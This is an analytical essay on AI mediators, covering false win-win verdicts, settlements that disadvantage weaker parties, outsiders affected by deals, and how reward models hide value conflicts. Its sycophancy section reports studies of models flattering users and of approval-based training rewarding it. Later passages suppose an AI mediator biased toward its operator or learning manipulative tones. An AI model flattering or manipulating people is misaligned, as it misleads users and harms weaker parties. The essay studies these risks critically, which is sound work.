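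Satisfaction ratings do not reliably show whether a settlement benefits both parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), which uses language models to play both the parties and the mediator, scores satisfaction separately because a party can accept a settlement and still be unhappy with it. But the tenant may also be pleased with $1,500 if nobody has told her that a court would probably award her $3,000.

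A signature is still some evidence that a deal benefits the signer. The evidence is fairly strong when the signer knows the fallback, understands the terms, has time to think and can refuse without much harm. It is much weaker when the signer learned about the fallback from the mediator that wrote the proposal.

### Rewards for settling

Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus only if the parties agreed. The bonus ranged from $1.50 to $3.00, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. This is a reasonable way to encourage mediators to look for trades, but a mediator who saw that a deal would be bad for one party would lose at least $1.50 by helping that party leave.

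Each party's score was the sum of what it got on each issue, which could not be negative, and walking away scored zero, so every settlement scored at least as well as no settlement. This made sense for a study of joint gains, but we can't learn from the results whether the mediators would have pushed people into bad deals.

The AI mediator had no bonus to earn, but it received the same list of reasons to step in as the human mediators. The list included deadlock and unreasonable demands, but not warning someone that they might do better by leaving. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the humans. Suggesting trades often is useful when trades exist, but to find out whether the AI could tell when they did, one would have to check whether it suggested fewer to parties whose priorities were nearly the same.

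Research on human negotiation is similarly slanted toward agreement. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words that suggest agreement and only 232 of words that suggest an impasse, even though they searched for more impasse words. They also point out that the zone of possible agreement is much wider in popular exercises than in everyday deals. It is between 72 and 100 percent in two of the exercises and around 5 percent for car purchases. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, add that some studies reward participants for agreeing, which can artificially reduce the number of impasses.

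A language model that learned about negotiation from such material would have had few examples in which walking away was the right choice. It is unknown whether this makes models settle too readily.

### Language models with nothing to agree on

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as buyers or sellers negotiating a single price with a simulated opponent. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations. In 600 of these, no price could suit both sides, because the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept. Twelve of the models never made a deal in those cases, and the other made one.

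This is much better than what researchers had seen in earlier models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarizes studies in which models accepted deals worse than no deal, gave in to pressure from opponents, or walked away when a good deal was available.

Zhang and colleagues gave each model a numerical limit that it must not cross. The simulated opponent never crossed its own limit, so a bad deal could happen only if the model ignored an explicit instruction. A mediator has a harder job because it must work out both parties' limits from what they choose to tell it.

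Refusing bad deals is not enough. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, made no bad deals, but it also failed to agree in 48 percent of the negotiations where a good deal was possible, while most of the other models failed in fewer than 5 percent. In another version of the task, where profit depended on the resale value, several costs and the size of the order, about a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money. This suggests that a model can respect a limit it has been given and still fail to work out what the limit should be. The newer models did much better overall.

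### Flattery

Sycophancy is AI models' tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. One cause is that companies train models on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If people prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one even slightly more often than the reverse, this training will push the chatbot toward flattery, although nobody intended it.

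Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models sided with the person describing a personal conflict. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided against the writer. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these posts.

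The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the first experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined that they were the writer, whom readers had judged to be wrong. Each participant saw an AI response that either supported the writer's actions or agreed with the readers. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the supportive response rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

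In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet in both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would reward the version that made people less willing to make amends.

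The size of these effects is harder to interpret than their direction. In the first experiment, the comparison response told people they were wrong, so the 2.04-point difference combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tries to separate the two by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its studies also include an AI that challenges the user. The neutral AI is the more relevant comparison for mediation.

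*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tests four versions of an assistant, ranging from objective to very sycophantic, and distinguishes how highly people rate the assistant from what they think or write after using it. Developers of an AI mediator would need to make the same distinction, because both parties could rate a conversation highly even if it left one of them with a bad deal.

None of these studies included a mediator or the other person in the conflict, so it is an inference that an AI that flatters one user might also mislead two parties. The inference is plausible because a mediator talking to both sides at once can't please them by telling each that the other is wrong. Telling them that they can both come out ahead is more likely to please both, so a mediator trained on the parties' ratings could learn to say it too often.

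But flattery could also prevent agreement. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that if a mediator interviewed the parties separately and told each that they were in the right, both would become less willing to compromise, and a good deal might fail. The closest evidence from mediation is that students cared slightly more about the issues after using Bergen and Kraus's first system, which was overly affirming. The other roommates were fictional, so the study could not show whether this would lead to more bad deals or fewer good ones. The second version was less affirming, which shows that developers can reduce at least the most visible kind of flattery.

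### How often a win-win verdict would be right

When joint gains are rare, even an accurate mediator can be wrong most of the times it reports one. Suppose a mediator reports 90 percent of real joint gains, but also wrongly reports a joint gain in 20 percent of zero-sum disputes. If 30 of 100 disputes contain a joint gain, it correctly reports 27 of them and wrongly reports a joint gain in 14 of the other 70, so 27 of its 41 reports, or 66 percent, are right. If only 10 of the 100 disputes contain a joint gain, it makes 9 correct reports and 18 false ones, so 33 percent are right.

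| Disputes with a joint gain, out of 100 | Real gains announced | False gains announced | Share of announcements that are right | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 33% | 1 |
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 66% | 3 |
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 87% | 6 |

The mediator is equally skilled in all three rows. It classifies 81 of 100 disputes correctly in the first row and 83 in the second, so a company could truthfully advertise it as "over 80 percent accurate" in both cases. But a win-win verdict would be correct only about half as often in the first row as in the second.

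Which row applies depends on the kind of dispute. In ordinary lawsuits, the parties seem to find or look for something beyond a payment in a tenth to a third of cases, though the true share could be higher. That makes the first two rows plausible for lawsuits. The last row is closer to disputes between people with a shared history.

Disputes that reach a mediator may also be less likely to contain a joint gain than disputes in general. If 60 of 100 disputes contain a joint gain and the parties find 45 of these gains on their own, only 15 of the remaining 55 (27 percent) contain one. Testing a mediator on all 100 would then overstate its reliability on the 55 that people bring to it.

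When joint gains are rare, avoiding false reports matters more than finding every real gain. In the first row, if a mediator detected all 10 real gains but still made 18 false reports, only 36 percent of the gains it reported would be real. If it detected 90 percent of real gains but made false reports in only 5 percent of zero-sum disputes, 67 percent would be real.

### Missing a real gain

A mediator that never announced a joint gain would avoid every false win-win, but it would be useless to parties who could both gain from a deal. Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without a deal. Neither side had wanted that outcome in 44 percent of cases, one side had in 39 percent, and both had in 17 percent. These figures rely on one party's recollections, and that party may not have known what the other side wanted. But they suggest that missed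 deals are common, and that more than half of failed negotiations ended without a deal because at least one side preferred that outcome.

Telling people that a dispute is zero-sum may also discourage them from talking at all. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports a survey of 205 MBA students in which those who saw negotiations as more zero-sum were more apprehensive about starting them. The correlation was weak (0.21), and the survey cannot show that the belief caused the apprehension.

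Even bitter conflicts can contain a joint gain. Cavatorta and colleagues found that Israelis and Palestinians had opposing views of most possible changes to the status quo, but that Palestinians valued unrestricted access to holy sites and Israelis did not see it as harmful. A mediator would miss this if it treated the whole conflict as zero-sum, but if it called a deal mutually beneficial because the deal included this access, it might be overlooking settlement building, which Palestinians most wanted to stop.

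The weight each error deserves depends on how much harm it does. If 10 of 100 disputes contain a joint gain, the mediator in the table finds 9 of them and makes 18 false reports. Assuming the parties would not find the gains themselves, this mediator is better than one that never reports a joint gain only if the benefit of finding a gain is more than twice the harm of a false report. If 30 of 100 disputes contain a joint gain, the benefit has to be only a little over half the harm of a false report.

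A false report of mutual benefit does little harm if it only wastes an hour before the parties realize they have nothing to trade. The harm can be serious if someone signs away a legal claim or gives up a house, because those decisions are hard to reverse. Schweinsberg and colleagues note that a poor agreement can turn out worse than no deal, for example if one side sabotages it or the parties end up in court anyway.

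Missing a gain is worse when the fallback is destructive, as in a long strike, a custody battle or a war. It is also worse if the parties treat the mediator's verdict as final and stop looking for a gain. A mediator could reduce the harm from both errors by presenting a joint gain as a proposal for the parties to check. If it told the nurses, "This helps only if Christmas matters less to you than New Year's Day. Does it?", the second nurse could say no.

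### A test with known payoffs

Researchers could measure both error rates directly by giving AI mediators disputes whose payoffs they know, including some that are fully zero-sum. The iron, coal and sulfur task would be a good starting point, because small changes to the numbers change the correct answer:

- In the original version, both sides gain by trading iron for coal.
- If all three materials matter equally to both sides, every deal has the same total, and no deal is better for both than another.
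- If each side has another offer worth $2,700, no deal can beat both offers, and they should walk away.

The story and the wording would stay the same, so a mediator could not get the right answer by recognizing the type of dispute. The mediator would interview each side and see any offers they exchanged, but would not see the payoff tables. Ideally, the parties would be people paid according to their payoffs, which would give them a real reason to mislead the mediator.

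The mediator would then have to say whether any deal is better for both sides than no deal, and whether any deal is better for both sides than the one on the table. Researchers would compare its answers with the payoffs. They should score the two answers separately, because in the version with three equally important materials, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, whichever deal is on the table.

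*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate, notes that a party who would do equally well with or without a deal may reasonably walk away because of the risk or effort involved. The test should therefore not count a deal as a joint gain if it leaves both parties no better off than they would be without one.

Researchers could also run each dispute twice, once telling the mediator to help the parties settle and once telling it to report accurately whether an agreement could benefit all of them. Any increase in false reports of mutual benefit under the first instruction would show how much the goal of settling distorts its judgment. With 600 zero-sum disputes, a measured false-report rate of 20 percent would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

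A mediator could do well on this test and still help when there is no joint gain. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could identify where a group agrees and disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. Similarly, a mediator could tell a buyer and a seller that they agree on the delivery date, that their interests are completely opposed on price, and that they might split the difference or ask an expert for a valuation.

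As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on an AI mediator. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it tested negotiators who knew their own limits. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* tests mediators, but it measures success rate, satisfaction, consensus and litigation risk, none of which shows whether a joint gain existed. Yang and Nyarko suggest that future experiments use payoffs that researchers can score objectively. Adding zero-sum disputes to such an experiment would let researchers estimate how often an AI mediator reports a joint gain that doesn't exist.

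## Costs to weaker parties and to people outside the negotiation

An agreement can leave every party better off than it would be without a deal and still be unjust, because a party with poor alternatives has reason to accept poor terms. A mediator could help produce such agreements even if it never falsely reported that a deal benefited every party. Agreements can also harm people who had no part in making them.

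### An employee who settles for less than her claim

An employee says her former employer owes her $20,000 in overtime. She has a 75 percent chance of winning all of it in court, so her expected award is $15,000. A trial would take two years and cost each side $6,000. If she can afford to wait, she should refuse anything below $9,000, and the employer should refuse to pay more than $21,000.

If she has no savings, she would have to borrow to pay her rent until the trial ended. The interest would cost her $4,000, so she would accept as little as $5,000. If she also has no lawyer and believes her chance of winning is only 50 percent, going to court looks worthless to her.

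| Her situation | Least she would accept | Settlement that splits the gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait and knows her odds | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Has to borrow while she waits | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| Has to borrow and underestimates her odds | $0 | $10,500 |

The employer owes her the same amount in every row, and it has little reason to offer an equal split. If she has to borrow and accepts an offer of $6,000, she gains $1,000 compared with going to court, and the employer saves $15,000. But she gives up 60 percent of her expected award.

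In *Against Settlement*, an attack on the movement to keep disputes out of court, the law professor Fiss (1984) argued that a poor plaintiff may lack the information to predict what a court would do, may need the money immediately, and may be unable to pay for a trial. Fiss also argued that settling does not spare the plaintiff the cost of a trial, because the defendant can estimate that cost and subtract it from the offer.

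This last argument depends on how the parties bargain. In the first row, the plaintiff could just as easily add the employer's $6,000 to her demand, and an equal split gives her the whole expected award. The employer can subtract her costs only if it is in a stronger position, for example because it can credibly make a final offer. Fiss thought rich defendants are rarely as anxious to settle as poor plaintiffs.

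Fiss accepted that money also influences trials, since it buys better lawyers. But a judge can try to offset this by asking questions, calling witnesses and inviting outsiders to contribute. Fiss expected these measures to help only a little, but he thought it mattered that courts try to counteract inequalities of wealth, whereas in bargaining those inequalities count as legitimate.

His other main objection was that settlement keeps judges from doing their public job, which he saw as interpreting and enforcing the values in constitutions and statutes. If the employer underpaid 50 people by $20,000 each, it saved $1 million. Ten of them might sue and settle for $6,000 each, so the employer would pay $60,000 and could keep underpaying people. A public ruling in one case could show the other 49 that they have a claim.

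### Prejudice and the pressure to agree

Other critics argued that informal procedures make prejudice worse. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) summarizes a 1985 argument by Richard Delgado and colleagues: circumstances can encourage or restrain prejudice, and courts restrain it through formal rules and an expectation of fairness, which mediation largely lacks.

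Some experimental evidence supported this. In 1972, John Thibaut and colleagues gave male law students a test case and a list of the factors they could and could not lawfully consider. Even students who admitted a bias gave less weight to the unlawful factors. But the students were deciding a case, whereas in mediation the prejudice may come from the other party, who is free to refuse a concession for any reason.

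Trina Grillo, a law professor, argued in 1991 that divorce mediation pressures women to appear cooperative. A wife who keeps asking for more support can then look like the obstacle to an agreement, even if she is entitled to that support. LaFree and Rack describe a related concern among feminist legal scholars that women may settle for less because they value relationships more than money.

The anthropologist Laura Nader criticized the movement for alternatives to court as a means of control that pacifies people with grievances and puts harmony ahead of justice. In *Three Ways of Looking at Dispute Resolution*, Mamo (2019) similarly complains that the search for "win-win" resolutions seems to let a few parties consistently win more than others.

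### The case for settlement

In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, Menkel-Meadow (1995) accuses such critics of "litigation romanticism", by which she means comparing real settlements with an idealized court. Courts usually award money, even to someone who wanted an apology or a different working arrangement. They also tend to declare one side the winner even when the facts are uncertain or both sides have a good legal argument. She argues that dividing the money in those cases may be more just than awarding it all to one side.

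She also says the critics contradict themselves. They complain both that settlements reflect raw power and that settlements split the difference without principle, but a party strong enough to win would have no reason to give up half. This is a fair reply to anyone who makes both complaints about the same settlement, but it doesn't help the employee, whose employer gives up much less than half.

Menkel-Meadow came to agree partly with Fiss after two months of mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles. The parties mostly wanted their money, but their lawyers argued about how a jury's racial composition would affect the value of a claim, and about whether anyone in the city stops at a yellow light. She concluded that even the smallest cases can raise questions of public importance.

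Issacharoff also uses the example of a minor car accident in *The Public Value of Settlement*, arguing that nobody wants two motorists to spend their lives in court over it. Fiss had expected this kind of reply. He answered that lawsuits involving unequal wealth, groups that cannot easily consent, or a need for a public ruling probably make up most of the courts' work, and that one school desegregation case matters more than many car accident cases.

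Moffitt (2009) argues in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)* that the choice between courts and settlement is a false one, because people negotiate based on what they think a court would do and rely on courts to enforce what they sign. He suggests opposing any procedure, in court or out, that handles unequal power badly, lets representatives put their own interests ahead of their clients', or denies people meaningful access to a court. These criteria are a better test than the label "settlement", and the employee's $6,000 would probably fail it. Mamo thinks many replies to Fiss and Delgado missed their point by answering concerns about rights with arguments about efficiency or relationships.

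### Small claims in New Mexico

LaFree and Rack tested the critics' predictions on small claims filed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. Judges decided some of the cases, and pairs of trained volunteers mediated others in sessions that typically lasted 70 minutes. The researchers compared 306 court decisions with 153 mediated settlements, using the amount awarded or agreed as a fraction of the amount claimed. They used "Anglo" for non-Hispanic whites, and most of the people they classed as minorities were Hispanic.

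| Group | Claimants received in court | Claimants received in mediation | Respondents paid in court | Respondents paid in mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% | 75.4% | 65.2% |

Minority men who brought claims received 18 percentage points less than Anglo men in court and 31 points less in mediation. For minority women, the gap was 8 points in court and 25 in mediation. Among people being sued, however, the gaps between Anglo men and minorities were smaller in mediation than in court. Anglo women did better in mediation than in court whether they were suing or being sued, which is evidence against the view that mediation disadvantages women in general. But these were small claims, and Grillo was writing about divorce.

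Much of the difference came from the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more likely to be collecting business debts, for example, and such claims usually succeed. Once LaFree and Rack adjusted for the type of case, its size, the presence of lawyers and similar factors, they found no significant ethnic or gender gap in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 points less than Anglo men. Minority women received an estimated 15 points less, but that difference was not statistically significant. These estimates are based on only 27 men and 21 women.

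If some people receive less because they cannot afford a lawyer, adjusting for lawyers may also hide part of the injustice that Fiss had in mind. Having a lawyer was associated with a 28-point increase in what claimants received in court, but only a non-significant 4-point increase in mediation. The results suggest that mediation may reduce the advantage of having a lawyer while increasing the disadvantage of belonging to a minority.

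The mediators' ethnicity mattered too. When both mediators were Anglo, Anglo claimants received 71.5 percent of what they asked for and minority claimants 37.4 percent. When both were minorities, the figures were 60.7 and 49.5 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. But matching mediators to claimants is not a dependable remedy. In the six cases where minority women had two female mediators, they received an average of only 6 percent.

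LaFree and Rack suspect several causes. Defendants made fewer concessions to minority claimants, who also dropped their claims about three times as often as Anglo claimants (16.7 versus 5.7 percent). Minority claimants settled about twice as often for something other than money, such as a repair. The percentages in the table leave those settlements out, so they do not show everything minority claimants gained from mediation.

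*MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), an earlier report on the same research, found that minority women were the most satisfied with mediation, although they were more likely to receive less as claimants and pay more as respondents. White women, who paid less in mediation, were the least satisfied. One Hispanic jeweler sued an Anglo businessman for damaging a silver belt buckle and settled without being paid. She said she was not happy with the result and had been uncomfortable confronting him, yet she rated herself "very satisfied".

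Avoiding a confrontation may have been worth more to her than the buckle. A less comfortable explanation, based on Nader's critique, is that she had learned to put up with a loss to keep the peace, and a satisfaction score cannot distinguish between the two.

The study has other limits. Researchers selected cases for mediation at random, but the parties could decline, and about a quarter of the court cases had already failed in mediation, so the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. The study also counted what people agreed to pay, and some people never pay. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reports that in earlier studies people complied with mediated agreements more often than with court decisions. A claimant who settles for 60 percent of a claim and receives it does better than one who wins the full amount and collects half. Fiss suggested that people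 may comply with settlements more often simply because settlements require less of them.

### People outside the negotiation

An external party is someone who is affected by an agreement but doesn't take part in negotiating it. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen and BMW, which the European Union accused of agreeing to delay technology that reduces diesel emissions. The delay saved the companies money and left the public breathing dirtier air.

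Zhang and colleagues studied whether negotiators would help outsiders when helping cost them nothing. They ran four experiments with 458 participants, mostly students, who played trading-post managers negotiating over eight goods.

In the second experiment, 31 pairs negotiated face to face over eight goods. With four of the goods, the negotiators could make trades that benefited them both. With the other four, including stone and iron, they could make trades that helped external parties. Stone and iron were each worth up to 280 points to either negotiator, so each earned 280 points whether they split both goods evenly or one took all the stone and the other all the iron. The external parties received 800 points if the negotiators split both goods evenly, but 960 or 640 if each negotiator took all of one good, depending on who took which. The participants could see the external parties' payoffs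 but not each other's, so trades that helped the external parties were easier to find than trades that benefited both negotiators.

Pairs earned 2,836 points for themselves and 2,741 for the external parties, each out of a possible 3,040. The difference was large compared with the variation between pairs (*d* = 0.94). Splitting every good evenly would have given each side 2,720 points, so the negotiators achieved about 36 percent of the possible improvement for themselves and about 7 percent for the external parties.

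Zhang and colleagues' description of this neglect as irrational seems too strong, because participants' bonuses depended on their own results, and someone who cares only about a bonus has no reason to choose the helpful trade over the harmful one. The external parties' score was close to what pairs would have produced by ignoring them. The finding still matters for anyone who assumes that negotiators will help outsiders whenever they can do so without hurting their own results.

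The other experiments found the same pattern, with one exception:

- In the first, 76 people made offers online with full information about everyone's payoffs. The total for all parties averaged 3,441 points when the available trade was with the other negotiator, and 3,325 when it was with an external party (partial η² = 0.05, meaning that this difference accounted for about 5 percent of the relevant variation).
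- In the third, with 105 pairs, the corresponding totals were 4,471 and 4,173 when the external parties lost as the negotiators gained (partial η² = 0.18). When the external parties gained along with the negotiators, the totals were 4,524 and 4,461, and the difference was not significant.

The exception suggests that people can find trades that help outsiders but are less willing to look for them when the outsiders' interests oppose their own, which is when outsiders most need protection.

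In the fourth experiment, half of the 55 pairs first answered questions about how they and the external parties might affect each other in the future. The others answered questions about the goods. Thinking about interdependence raised the external parties' score from 1,814 to 1,921 (partial η² = 0.14) and reduced the gap between their score and the negotiators' by about a third. The negotiators' own score did not change significantly.

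An AI mediator could easily ask similar questions, but they might not help everyone. The prompt was about future dealings, so participants may have been thinking of people who could later reward or punish them. Future generations can't do either, and a single customer of a large company has little power to. The experiments also involved small stakes and no mediator.

### What an AI mediator could change

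These problems are real, but AI's likely effects on them are conjecture, because no study described here tested whether AI mediators treat weaker parties worse than human mediators do.

Cheap mediation could help people whose claims are too small to justify a lawyer, but the record of human programs gives some reason for caution. Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996), in *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation*, found that referring American federal cases to these programs did not significantly change how long the cases took, what they cost or how fair lawyers thought they were. An AI mediator would cost less than a human one, but most of the expense of a lawsuit comes from things other than the mediator.

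A free mediator would also leave the employee's fallback unchanged. If AI instead helped her prepare for trial for $2,000 rather than $6,000, the least she would accept would rise by $4,000, even if she never went to court. Telling her that her chance of winning was 75 percent, not 50, would raise that minimum by $5,000. But a mediator that corrects one side's estimate may seem partisan to the other. The mediators in New Mexico had instructions not to predict what a court would do, a rule that treats both sides alike but leaves a party without a lawyer at a disadvantage.

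An AI mediator might also be biased. If it took a claim less seriously because of the claimant's name or way of writing, it could repeat the New Mexico pattern in thousands of cases. This bias would be easier to detect than a human mediator's, because researchers could give the system the same dispute many times, change only the names, and compare the terms it proposed. LaFree and Rack had to draw their conclusions from 48 minority claimants in mediation, whose cases all differed.

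Human mediators already manipulate people. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, describes common techniques in an article reprinted in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a collection of readings for a federal court's ethics event. A mediator may exaggerate progress early to keep people talking, then warn of a stalemate when a deal is close to get a last concession. Some encourage the parties to skip lunch. Coben also cites a 1997 law review article by John Cooley, which describes a mediator who invents a demand so that one side can later appear to drop it.

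Florida and Minnesota forbid some false statements by mediators, but Coben thinks most manipulation is too subtle for rules to catch. An AI mediator could keep a complete record of what it told each side, which would make it easy to prove that it had invented a demand. The record would be less useful if the system had learned which tone makes a worried person give in, because each message might look harmless.

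An AI mediator's operator may have its own stake in the result. Fiss pointed out that lawyers and insurers sometimes agree to settlements that suit them better than they suit their clients, and that a union president may settle to protect his own position. The operator might be an online marketplace that wants to keep its sellers, or a firm whose largest customer is an insurer. LaFree and Rack discuss Marc Galanter's distinction between "repeat players", who have many similar disputes, and people who have only one. An operator would have more reason to please the repeat player, who decides whether to renew the operator's contract.

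A small bias in the repeat player's favor could be profitable and hard to notice. If a marketplace's mediator handled 10,000 disputes worth an average of $500 and proposed refunds that were $15 too low on average, the sellers would keep an extra $150,000 in total. Every buyer might still prefer the refund to going to court. A buyer who saw only one case could not detect the bias, though an outside auditor could find it by comparing many cases.

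The operator would also know things the parties did not. If 40 employees separately complained to the same mediator about unpaid overtime, the operator could see the pattern, while each employee might believe she was alone. Menkel-Meadow reports that Luban, in a later article, was willing to tolerate settlements if their terms and the underlying facts were public. Publishing summaries without names would preserve some of the benefit of disclosure, though it might discourage people from speaking candidly to the mediator.

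*When Silence Isn't a Choice* (Bachar, 2025) proposes another safeguard, modeled on the questions that American judges ask defendants who plead guilty. Before a settlement took effect, someone would check that the plaintiff understood what she was giving up and was agreeing voluntarily. This could correct the employee's mistake about her odds, particularly if the person asking did not work for the mediator's operator. But it would not help her if she understood everything and accepted $6,000 because her rent was due.

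## Consequences for AI meant to serve people with different values

A chatbot with millions of users faces many of the same disagreements as a mediator, but it can often leave them unresolved. If one grieving person wants religious comfort and another wants secular advice, the chatbot can give each the answer they prefer, and neither loses anything. But a city deciding whether to close streets to cars has to choose one policy for everyone. Methods that work well for private answers can therefore hide conflicts over decisions that people have to share.

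### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things people may mean when they call an AI system pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the system answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
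- **Distributional pluralism:** the system gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the difference with a hypothetical city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In the city, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current car access.

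| Approach | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three positions |
| Steerable, when asked to put people with limited mobility first | An argument for exempting vehicles that carry them |
| Distributional | "Expand broadly" in 50 percent of answers, "expand with exemptions" in 30 percent, "keep current access" in 20 percent |
| Search for common ground | "Our streets should be safe, and everyone should be able to get around" |

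Only the common-ground approach aims for a single text that people with different views will all endorse. That text may not match anyone's original answer, and it may leave out the points they disagree about. For example, a visitor who read only the last line of the table would not learn that a fifth of the city opposes any expansion.

Overton pluralism suits advice, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and giving every view equal space can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Steerable pluralism helps someone who wants a speech written from one point of view, but it can reduce a group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but for a general chatbot, it is unclear whose opinions the system should match, and the system would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

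A system can predict a population's overall preferences correctly while being wrong about every group in it. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts 50 percent support overall, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A mediator that relied on this model would offer each group the option that most of the other group prefers.

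*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes a similar problem in conversation. If a chatbot told every supporter and every opponent of car-free streets that they were right, its answers as a whole would match the city's opinions, but none of its users would encounter a view they disagreed with.

### How training hides a conflict

The standard reward model for training chatbots gives each answer a single score, which it learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It assumes that:

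**chance that a person prefers answer X to answer Y = e^(score of X) ÷ (e^(score of X) + e^(score of Y))**

When a model learns from people who want different things, its training data doesn't record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough data and evenly chosen pairs of answers, such a model ranks answers by how often they win against the other answers on average. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

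Suppose half of the people comparing answers support car-free streets and half oppose them. The table shows how much each group would value four possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward model is trained only on which of two answers each person prefers.

| Answer | Value to supporters | Value to opponents | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expand car-free streets" | 10 | 0 | 50% |
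| "Keep streets open to cars" | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| "Streets should work for everyone" | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| A refusal to answer | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The bland answer gets the highest score, although it is nobody's first choice. It beats each side's favorite only half the time, but everyone prefers it to a refusal. The fitted model predicts that 63 percent of people would choose the bland answer over "expand", but only 50 percent would. Without the refusal as an option, the other three answers would tie.

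Here the bland answer is a poor compromise, because each group values it at 3, while a coin toss between the two sides' favorites would give each group an average of 5. If both groups valued the bland answer at 7, it would be a good compromise, but they would make the same choices between pairs of answers. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a compromise that is better for both groups than the coin toss from one that is worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people differ in ways the data do not record, no method can always rank answers by average benefit using only such comparisons.

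*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss. It describes the person whose preferences such a model learns as a "mythical" user, and defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that training achieves. In the streets example, the distortion is 5 divided by 3, or about 1.7.

The compromise may also fail to meet a minority's needs. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a small annoyance but may leave poorer students unaware of a grant that could help them pay for college.

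People who know how the training works can exploit it. If supporters of car-free streets falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the bland answer, all four answers would tie. Parties to a mediation have a similar reason to exaggerate, but a mediator can at least ask them follow-up questions.

### Data that keep disagreement visible

A reward model can learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the streets example, such a model should learn that people agree the bland answer is mediocre but disagree sharply about "expand".

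They tested the method on a dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model's training data did not show which criterion applied to which comparison. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, and 77 percent when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. The figure fell to 53 percent when it was trained on both, a sign that people were judging by conflicting standards.

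The researchers then scored each answer using the low end of the model's range of scores. A standard reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The best version using the low end did so for 13 percent, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

This is a sensible precaution against dangerous answers, but it would worsen the problem of bland answers. Half the people in the streets example value "expand" at 0, while everyone values the bland answer at 3, so a cautious model would choose the bland answer. When people disagree about values, it is better to use the range of scores to detect the disagreement and show it to them.

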